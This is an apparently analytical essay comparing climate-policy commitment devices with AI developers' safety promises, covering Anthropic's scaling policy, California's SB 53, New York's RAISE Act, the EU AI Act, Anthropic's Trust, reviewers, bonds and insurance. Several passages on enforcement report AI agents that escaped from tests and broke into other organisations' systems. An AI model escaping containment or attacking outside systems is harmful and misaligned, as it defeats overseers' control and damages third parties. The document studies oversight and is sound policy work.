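An if-then commitment is an adjustment rule, the type of promise that produced the best results in Jakob and Brunner's model of carbon regulation. The model also gives some support to Karnofsky's worry about rigid promises, because it implies that a fixed target should be less binding when the regulator expects to learn a lot. AI developers learn quickly, and a detailed list of safeguards may soon be out of date. But an announcement without a penalty (θ = 0) has no effect in the model. The model therefore supports a promise that allows for new evidence, but not one that the promiser can change without penalty.

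The rule also needs a trigger that everyone can observe and the affected company cannot influence. But an AI developer trains the model, designs many of the tests and interprets the results, so even a large penalty can be ineffective.

In the earlier example, a company whose rival continues loses 10 by pausing. Suppose its model has crossed the threshold, and now let θ be the company's total loss from a breach that outsiders discover. If the company announces the result and continues, it loses θ. If it decides that the model has not crossed the threshold, it loses θ only if outsiders can show otherwise, so its expected loss is qθ, where q is the probability that they can.

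With θ = 20 and q = 0.25, the company loses 10 if it pauses, 20 if it openly breaks its promise and 5 on average if it denies that the threshold applies. A penalty of 20 would be enough to make the company pause if everyone could see the evidence, but here it loses least by denying that the threshold applies. It would pause only if θ exceeded 10/0.25 = 40.

This can happen without lying, because a company may sincerely believe the more convenient interpretation of an unclear test. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. His account suggests the incentive was real but cannot show how much that incentive affected the results.

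A promise can partly counter this incentive by specifying what happens when the evidence is unclear. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. That rule led Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold for automated AI research if Anthropic determines that it does. Anthropic must still discuss the evidence in its risk reports, but uncertainty alone no longer counts as crossing the threshold.

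People who can see the evidence are best placed to challenge Anthropic's judgement. Before July 2026, the company promised to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give other staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. The company is growing and has good reasons to protect sensitive information, but fewer people can now check its conclusions against all the evidence.

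A developer has little control over its rivals' safeguards, so they are harder for it to manipulate than its own test results. But making a promise depend on them creates a different problem, because the developer also knows little about them. Karnofsky says this is why Anthropic kept its competitor commitments limited, and he considers them mainly a signal of its intentions. Such commitments could have more effect if rivals shared strong evidence of their safeguards.

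Better evidence can also make the same penalty effective. In the example, if the probability that outsiders could establish a breach rose from 25% to 60%, the expected penalty for denial would rise from 5 to 12. The company would then prefer to pause, even with θ still at 20.

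## Writing the promise into law

Brunner and colleagues review three ways to make a carbon policy more credible: passing a law, handing decisions to an independent agency, and giving investors a financial stake in the policy's survival. They call these approaches "palliative", which suggests they expect the approaches to reduce the problem without solving it.

A minister who has only announced a carbon price can abandon it in a speech. If the price is in a statute, the government must first find parliamentary time, defend the change in public and win a vote, often in two chambers. Until then, courts can hold ministers to the existing law. These requirements make the policy harder to abandon, and the delay gives people who relied on it time to organise.

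One parliament usually cannot stop the next from repealing its laws, so a statute binds ministers more firmly than it binds a parliamentary majority. In Britain, this difference can be small, because a single party often wins an outright majority and its ministers usually have the votes to change the law. Changing the law is harder for coalition governments, since a party that wants to drop a policy must first persuade its partners.

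### How national climate laws have fared

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 passed with only a handful of votes against it. It requires the government to set a cap on national emissions for each five-year period about twelve years in advance. It also sets a target for 2050, which was an 80% cut until 2019 and is now net zero, meaning that the country emits no more than it removes. Ministers may change that target only if climate science or international law or policy has developed significantly.

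Campaigners have enforced the Act in court. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that ministers had approved their climate plans without good enough information about whether the plans would meet the caps, and the government had to produce new ones. But the courts cannot stop Parliament from repealing the Act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won power, although a Conservative government had set the net-zero target six years earlier.

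Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 gave each sector of the economy a binding emissions limit for every year to 2030. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Act left too much of the burden to the years after 2030 and so threatened the freedom of younger people. Parliament responded with stricter targets. The transport sector then missed its limit year after year, and in 2024 parliament stopped enforcing the limits sector by sector. It kept the national target for 2030, but the transport ministry no longer had to produce an emergency programme whenever its sector fell short.

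Australia began charging large emitters A$23 a tonne in July 2012. The opposition promised to repeal the charge, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. The new government kept the tax cuts that had compensated households, so most voters lost nothing from the repeal. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a state-owned lender to clean energy projects, survived because the Senate refused to abolish it.

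The EU's emissions trading system is hard to dismantle, because a change needs a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most national governments. Delaying a new system is easier. In December 2025 negotiators weakened the promise of a second trading system, for road fuel and heating, by agreeing to postpone its start from 2027 to 2028, because many governments feared higher fuel bills.

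The British and Australian laws differed most in their initial political support. Britain's main opposition party had voted for the Act and could not easily attack it for years afterwards, whereas Australia's had campaigned against the carbon price from the beginning. The Australian price also appeared in electricity bills immediately. Britain's early caps required much less, partly because a recession and the decline of coal lowered emissions anyway. The Act's long life is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it seems. Germany weakened its sector limits when they began to require unpopular action from a particular ministry.

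### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and the EU all require frontier developers to write their own safety thresholds, and none of the three sets the thresholds itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets out its main duties in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it responds to them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, though statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

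The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words, but requires the company to describe its approach "in detail". It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version softened the law before it took effect, cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

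The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. A code of practice explains how they can show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that the code is voluntary and that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has to obey the Act.

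| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market; the code applies to those that sign it |
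| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories promise to; the Act separately requires them to reduce systemic risks |
| May they weaken it? | Yes, if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but it must remain "state-of-the-art" and they must explain the change |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
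| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would risk a fine of at most $1 million for a violation in California and at most $600 million in the EU. Releasing a leading model a few weeks early could easily earn more than $1 million, so the American fines matter mainly because of the publicity and litigation that come with them.

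The EU code also regulates what a framework contains. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to leave a safety margin for errors in testing. Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must stop, with no general exception for when rivals are careless. One narrow allowance lets a company leave a model unprotected against theft if a more capable one is already free to download. The company still decides what counts as acceptable, but it must justify its criteria to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

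The American laws give companies a reason to make fewer commitments in the framework that the state can enforce. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. To punish a breach of the voluntary policy, a state official would probably have to show that Anthropic had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which is harder than showing that it broke a rule.

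### A threshold changed the week before a launch

Suppose a developer's framework requires strong protection against theft for any model that can automate AI research. Tests show that the developer's new model has reached this threshold, but the protection will not be ready for three months. The developer raises the threshold so that the model falls below it, then launches the model a week later.

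In California the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and its justification, so the public might not see either until more than three weeks after the launch. But the company must publish a report on the model by launch day, summarizing the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. It would struggle to write that report without either revealing the new threshold or misleading readers. The section does not specify which version of the framework applies between the change and its publication. California's attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the version the public could read. If a court disagreed, the launch could be lawful even if the timing suited the company.

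New York would require nothing until January 2027 and much the same as California after that.

Under the EU code, a signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If a company changes its threshold one week before launch, it must, on a strict reading, delay the launch or apply the old threshold. On a looser reading, the company only needs to have some confirmed framework by the two-week deadline and may still update it afterward. Either way, it must record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, which in this case means by launch day. It must also have written a report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office could then ask for stronger safeguards or for the model's withdrawal, but the company would not need its permission to launch.

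A higher penalty may not make a company pause if the company can still amend its threshold. In the previous section's example, a company whose rival continues loses 10 by pausing, and outsiders have a 25% chance of establishing that it crossed its threshold. If a law raises the total penalty for a proven breach from 20 to 50, the expected penalty for denying that the model has crossed the threshold rises from 5 to 12.5, so pausing becomes the better choice. But if the company can rewrite the threshold and lose only 3 in bad publicity, it will do that instead. In Jakob and Brunner's terms, the penalty θ applies to the gap between what the regulator announced and what it does. A promiser that can change the announcement at the last moment can close the gap without changing its conduct, so even a very large θ has no effect.

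A waiting period would make this harder. For example, a law could let companies tighten a threshold immediately but require 90 days' public notice before they loosened one, and the looser threshold would not apply to any model they had already tested. The wait would sometimes delay a sensible correction, such as replacing a test that had proved useless. As with a carbon price protected by parliamentary procedure, the company could still change its mind, but not in the week when it had to keep its promise. None of the three laws clearly requires such notice.

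### Enforcement to date

The clearest accusation under SB 53 concerns missing documents. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control. The law is well suited to such cases, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but much less suited to disputes about whether a safeguard was good enough.

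The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. SB 53 did not apply to the attack, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's definitions, which largely follow California's, suggest why. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and most other incidents only if they involve a catastrophic risk. An AI agent can break into another company's systems without meeting either condition. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

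California has since relied on investigation and litigation as well as its new reporting rules. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and in late September the Attorney General announced a subpoena demanding evidence from OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News reports that the state also considers the company's safety claims deceptive (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

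Public nuisance law is far older than SB 53, and a state can sue under it whether or not a company has followed its own framework. The deception claim instead bases liability on the company's public statements. If the state wins, developers will have more reason to keep their safety promises, but also more reason to promise less.

The European Commission calls informal talks with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If those fail, the AI Office can demand information, test models, require safeguards and request a recall. It can also impose fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) sets out. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three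 weeks after gaining these powers.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

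The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it does not, the EU's powers will begin too late for some of the most important thresholds, since a model that can automate AI research may be dangerous long before anyone sells it.

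### Proposals to let the US government block a model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act punish companies for breaking their own rules, but neither contains a procedure for stopping the launch of a dangerous model. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that its aim is transparency and acknowledges that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

Several federal proposals in 2026 would have gone further, including one that Anthropic made in June. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

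Their criticism is persuasive on the burden of proof. Even Anthropic had found its own tests for biological dangers inconclusive. A government with less access to the model would have to prove that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent. Anthropic's older policy had put the burden on the company. Arguably the government should have to prove something, since officials who could block any model at will might use that power against companies they disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. But a court could check for such abuse under a less demanding test, such as whether the company had failed to show that its safeguards met a published standard.

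The leaked bill would also have overridden (pre-empted) some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single national rule would spare companies from conflicting duties, such as California's 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident and New York's 72-hour one. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal one, companies could lose their legal duty to follow their own frameworks.

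The state laws were under threat from the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance has some of the same doubts as a wind farm's investors, because the state that made the rule may not be able to keep it in force.

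Another objection is that established companies favour rules that new competitors cannot afford. A large developer can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over billions of dollars in revenue. California and New York limit this problem by exempting companies with yearly revenue below $500 million from the framework duties. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, and SB 53 states that such models may need further legislation. If a federal power to block models depended on a model's capabilities instead of the company's size, it could apply to all companies and still place little burden on most of them.

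### When the law also binds rivals

A law can change a company's competitive position as well as its credibility. In the earlier example of a six-month pause, suppose a law fines either company 15 for continuing.

| Value to the company | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 50 | −10 |
| Company continues | 45 | −15 |

Pausing is now better by 5 whatever the rival does, so both companies pause, neither pays the fine, and each gains 50. They don't need to trust each other or negotiate an agreement that might violate antitrust law, as long as they expect the government to enforce the fine. Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise, that a lone pause helps careless rivals, would no longer apply.

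SB 53 and the RAISE Act hold each company to its own framework, so a developer with precise and demanding thresholds takes on more legal risk than one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The laws may therefore make strict promises more credible while encouraging companies to make weaker ones. The EU code reduces this difference in risk by requiring measurable levels and a state-of-the-art framework, but companies still set the levels.

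The law also does less to even out competition when a rival is abroad. If the fine applies to only one company, that company still pauses, since losing 10 is better than losing 15, but its foreign rival continues and gains 60. Legislators would then hear that their law was handing the industry to a foreign competitor, much as Anthropic argued that its own promise would, and they might relax the law for the same reason.

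A government can influence foreign companies by regulating access to its market. The AI Act applies to advanced models on the EU market wherever they were trained, somewhat as the EU's carbon border levy applies to imported goods. A developer in California or China that wants European customers has to comply. California's advantage is that several leading developers are based there. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) therefore expect California's implementation of SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

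But a foreign company can use its best model at home and sell a weaker one in Europe, or none at all. Someone in another country could still use the best model to attack European computers or design a pathogen that reaches Europe, and customs officers could not stop either at the border.

Only an international agreement could cover every leading developer. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU is also interested in a global agreement.

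The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach companies that no national law covers. But like the Paris Agreement, it would depend on governments to carry out what they sign, and Britain has not proposed a penalty for those that don't. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September. In the meantime, the compact gives British regulators no new power over a developer that changes its thresholds.

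## Giving outsiders the decision or putting money at stake

A law can make a promise harder to break, but the government or company that made the promise usually still decides how to carry it out. Brunner and colleagues review two other remedies that go further: an independent carbon agency and a financial stake for investors.

### A central bank for carbon

Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates because politicians facing an election are tempted to cut rates and worry about inflation later. Mash and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for carbon taxes. The government would appoint an "environmental policymaker" who gives less weight than the government does to aims such as low electricity bills. The role is modelled on a conservative central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

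Suppose, with invented numbers, that once firms have built their plants, whoever controls the carbon price sets it at

80 − 30w euros a tonne.

Here €80 is the damage that a tonne of emissions does, and w is the weight the decision-maker gives to electricity bills. The government's w is 1, so it will choose €50 once the plants exist. Before then, it would rather promise €65 to attract more investment, but firms can see that it will later prefer €50. An agency with a w of 0.5 prefers €65 even after firms have built, so they have reason to believe its promise of that price. A mandate can also be too narrow, because an agency that ignored bills altogether would set €80, more than the government wanted to promise.

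The agency can still respond to evidence. If new research lowers the estimated damage by €10, the agency cuts the price to €55. The promise doesn't need to specify that adjustment in advance.

Giving the decision to someone with a longer term in office also helps. A minister who cuts the carbon price may win votes within months and leave office before investors stop building. An agency head with a ten-year term gains no votes from a cut and will still be in charge when firms decide on their next plants.

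Grosjean and colleagues considered a European carbon central bank in a 2014 study, after the price of EU allowances had collapsed. According to Stiftung Mercator's summary, delegation could be appropriate if political uncertainty was the main cause of the low price. Another study from the same institute had found that market fundamentals explained at most 10% of the fall. This suggests that politics may have played a large part, but the unexplained remainder includes everything the researchers could not measure.

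The EU never created a carbon central bank, which would have required changing its treaties. It instead adopted the Market Stability Reserve, which follows a published formula. Prices recovered after the later reforms, so raising them evidently did not require such a bank.

The main objection to an agency is that a carbon price takes billions of euros from households and firms, who could not vote out the officials setting it. Ottmar Edenhofer, who directed the institute behind the 2014 study, said a carbon central bank would need democratic legitimacy at the European level. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate. As a similar compromise, a parliament could choose the emissions target and leave the carbon price to the agency, but this works only while voters accept the target.

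Economists who study central banks have also objected that delegation only moves the commitment problem, because a government that cannot bind itself to a price may be no better at binding itself to an agency. In 2013 Australia's new government abolished the Climate Commission, an advisory body, within days of taking office. It could not get the Senate to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which Parliament had created by statute. Ismer and Neuhoff (2006), in *Commitments through Financial Options*, add that central banks have been credible over the few years that matter for inflation, but low-carbon plants last long enough for governments to change the institutions around them.

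### The Trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial interest in the company some control over it. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original plan, under which the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. They now elect four of seven directors.

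Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The chair runs a global health organisation, and the other three current trustees are a former head of the US central bank, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. One seat is vacant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

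Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares, its seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share lapses if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

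The Trust has a majority on the board, but it doesn't fully control one of its four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's nominee for this "designated" director and put the matter to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove the director without alleging misconduct. The Trust therefore fully controls only three seats, the same number as the founders.

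If the two sides disagreed, the designated director could have the deciding vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such committees, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

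Employees may be good at holding a company to a safety promise, since some joined because of one. But many also own shares, which would lose value in a long pause. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse a decision that its board had the legal power to make. The board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within four days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.

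### Whether the trustees can stop a launch

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) states that the Trust can stop company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees are explicitly denied authority over daily management or strategy in the share filing. Both may be right if the Trust acts through its directors, who could overrule the chief executive. But acting through directors could be too slow to stop a launch, especially if the Trust first had to replace one.

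The Trust can directly veto only decisions that rest largely on the risks from other developers. The board could remove this veto without the trustees' consent by changing the scaling policy, but only if the Trust's own directors supported the change or were outvoted, which offers some protection.

The trustees also receive much of the evidence late. Anthropic promises to brief them regularly, but it normally sends them a risk report and the internal criticism of it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The company's charter before the listing entitled the Trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

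It is unclear who could now remove the Trust. In June Fortune (2026) reported a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of investors terminate it. In October loops found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. If a similar rule still applied after the listing and counted all votes, public shareholders could not use it without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes.

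OpenAI is subject to a more explicit check. A non-profit foundation controls its commercial business, and in an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework on its own but not the agreement, though it could ask to renegotiate. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised if the company did so.

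### Reviewers and evaluators

Anthropic also lets outsiders examine its evidence. It must commission an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers past its threshold for automated AI research and the published version omits too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the published version omits too much. The Trust can also request a review at any other time. Without that power, Anthropic could avoid a review by concluding that no model had crossed the threshold.

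The rules on independence are fairly strict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see everything Anthropic can legally show them, and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

But the outside reviewers cannot stop a launch. Anthropic sends them each report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Since it publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model, a model could be on sale for weeks before a reviewer objected. The company says it is working towards getting the reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

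The evaluators Anthropic promised to admit in September 2026 could notice problems much sooner. ABC News reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but unlike a bank, a company that invites evaluators can send them away. Doing so would at least attract attention, particularly if the evaluators could say publicly why they had left.

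| Outsider | Who chooses them | What they see | Can they stop a launch? | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Briefings and full risk reports | Directly in one case; otherwise only through directors | Before the listing, a large majority of investors |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Almost complete risk reports | No | Anthropic, by choosing others next time |
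| Embedded evaluators | The company that invites them | Much of what employees see | Nothing announced gives them this power | The company |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The OpenAI Foundation | Results of safety tests | Yes | The foundation |

None of these outsiders combines early access to the evidence, the power to stop a launch and protection from dismissal by people connected with the company. A carbon agency set up by statute would have more secure powers, since only parliament could take them away. The AI arrangements could still work together, for example if evaluators warned the Trust before a launch and the Trust's directors acted on the warning. To give that warning, the evaluators would need permission to contact the trustees without going through the chief executive.

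### Permits that last and options to sell

The remaining remedy leaves the decision with the government but gives other people a financial interest in it. One version is a long-dated permit, an allowance that a government sells now for emissions many years later. The economists Warwick McKibbin and Peter Wilcoxen have proposed permits that would let the owner emit one tonne every year indefinitely. Owners would lose money if the government later weakened its policy, so they would have a reason to oppose the change.

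If the government issues more carbon allowances and the price falls, only owners with more allowances than they need lose money. A steelmaker that owns 100,000 allowances for 2040 but will need 300,000 still has to buy 200,000, so a €15 fall in the price would save it €3 million. Owning an allowance also doesn't guarantee its value, because the government can create more without taking anyone's away.

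Ismer and Neuhoff's proposal protects the value directly. The government would sell put options, which give their owners the right to sell it an allowance at a fixed "strike" price. Suppose the strike price is €50 and the government lets its policy weaken until allowances trade at €30. An option's owner can then buy an allowance for €30 and sell it to the government for €50, so the government loses €20 per allowance. With 100 million options outstanding, it loses €2 billion.

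If the government deviated, it would owe the €2 billion, and it could not easily avoid paying by changing its announcement. Courts in liberal democracies protect property and contracts against the state, and Ismer and Neuhoff would add international arbitration in case national courts failed. If the government abolished emissions trading, the contract would treat the market price as zero and the government would owe the full €50. The government could strengthen its commitment by selling more options, or options with a higher strike price or a longer life.

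The options would also support the price, because their owners have to buy allowances before they can sell them to the government. If there are more options than surplus allowances, these purchases should bring the price back to about €50. The government could still adopt a stricter policy, since the options set only a minimum price.

They are less flexible when the price falls for a good reason. The government owes the same €20 whether the price falls because cheaper batteries reduce demand for allowances or because ministers give in to an industry lobby. It can avoid paying by issuing fewer allowances, but that tightens its policy whether or not the climate evidence supports doing so.

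An investor's gain depends on what the option costs. In the earlier example, a plant needed a carbon price of €50 and faced a 60% chance of €80 and a 40% chance of €20. A free option at €50 would remove the possible loss and raise the average gain from building now from €6 to €18 a tonne. Waiting a year would gain €17. But if traders still saw a 40% chance of €20, the option would be worth €12, and a company that paid that much would again gain only €6. Ismer and Neuhoff expect the options to be cheap because a government that has sold enough of them will be unlikely to let the price fall. Investors therefore benefit most if the options discourage the government from letting the price fall, or if the government gives them away.

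Some related contracts exist. In 2015 the World Bank began auctioning put options on credits from projects that cut methane emissions. These options guaranteed a price for the credits but did not bind a government to its climate policy. In 2024 Germany awarded 15-year contracts that compensate industrial firms if the carbon price is too low to cover the extra cost of cleaner production. If the price rises far enough, the firms have to pay the government. Ismer and Neuhoff consider this a drawback of such two-way contracts, because a company may owe money even while its plant is out of order, whereas the owner of a put option never owes anything.

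### An experiment on costly commitment

Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues (2017), in *Climate Policy Commitment Devices*, tested in the laboratory whether people restrain themselves more when they can commit at a cost. In the game, participants extracted a shared resource over time, with later players representing later generations. Extraction represented burning fossil fuels, and players did not know exactly where the dangerous threshold lay. The baseline version, which the researchers called "libertarian", had no intervention. Another version offered a costly commitment device, and a third reduced the uncertainty about the threshold.

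Participants extracted less in both altered versions. Dengler and colleagues infer that investments which lock an economy into carbon-free energy can serve as a commitment device, because they make returning to fossil fuels less attractive to later generations. The researchers used two further versions to examine the players' underlying social preferences and whether an "ecological dictatorship" would be viable.

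The experiment gives some support to the idea of making a breach unattractive in advance. It is less relevant to AI developers, because its players had to cooperate across generations, whereas developers compete at the same time and can lose customers to each other. It also did not test an independent agency or a contract with investors. The result on uncertainty may apply better to developers. If people hold back more when they know where the danger begins, developers could strengthen their promises by improving their tests, even without a new penalty. But a laboratory game involves far smaller stakes than a pause in AI development.

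### Bonds, insurance and contracts for AI

The closest AI equivalent of a put option would be a forfeitable bond. A developer would deposit money with a third party and forfeit the money if it broke a stated promise. American coal mining companies already post bonds that they lose if they fail to restore the land. Bonds for AI safety thresholds are still only an idea.

Suppose a pause would cost a developer $2 billion. A bond of slightly more than that would deter a breach if an arbitrator were certain to detect it, but the bond would have to exceed $8 billion if the chance of detection were only 25%. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, so the largest companies could afford this. The contract could also fix the wording of the threshold for several years, so that a company could not escape the penalty by rewriting its policy just before a launch.

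Choosing who receives the money is the harder problem. Schelling's house buyer could escape his bet if the seller paid the third party to call it off, and a developer might similarly pay the recipient to drop the claim. Spreading the claim among thousands of owners, as with put options, would make such a deal harder to arrange. But people who profit from a breach have a reason to allege one, so the arbitrator would need good evidence, perhaps from the embedded evaluators.

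Liability insurers already cover some ordinary failures of AI products, and they could make cover for larger disasters conditional on particular safeguards. A developer that lowered its threshold would pay a higher premium or lose its cover. For example, if weaker safeguards raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 3%, the annual premium needed to cover the expected loss would rise from $100 million to $300 million.

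*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers can counter this by monitoring their customers, charging careless ones more and refusing claims. However, they sometimes underprice risks to win business, or reward companies for completing checklists rather than reducing risk. Trout concludes that insurance has considerable potential to reduce harm from frontier AI, but that the market will not achieve this unaided. He proposes a legal mandate that would encourage the major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they would own together. Each developer would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research.

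Such a mutual remains a proposal, and it would face a limit that carbon options do not. Investors can exercise those options as long as the government has the money to honour them. Losses from the worst AI disasters could exceed the assets of any developer or insurer, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to make a claim.

Customers could also negotiate contracts that entitle them to a refund if the developer weakens its safety thresholds. Companies routinely negotiate terms on data protection and reliability, but no major developer is known to have accepted a penalty for changing a catastrophic-risk threshold. Customers would also be unreliable enforcers of a promise to pause, because they generally want the next model soon and might waive the penalty.

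Some companies issue bonds on which they must pay more interest if they miss a climate target. The Italian energy company Enel had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point on several of its bonds after missing its emissions target for 2023. A similar clause for AI developers is only hypothetical, and the penalty would have to be much larger to influence their decisions. On $10 billion of debt, a quarter of a point is $25 million a year, far less than a leading developer could earn by launching a model early.

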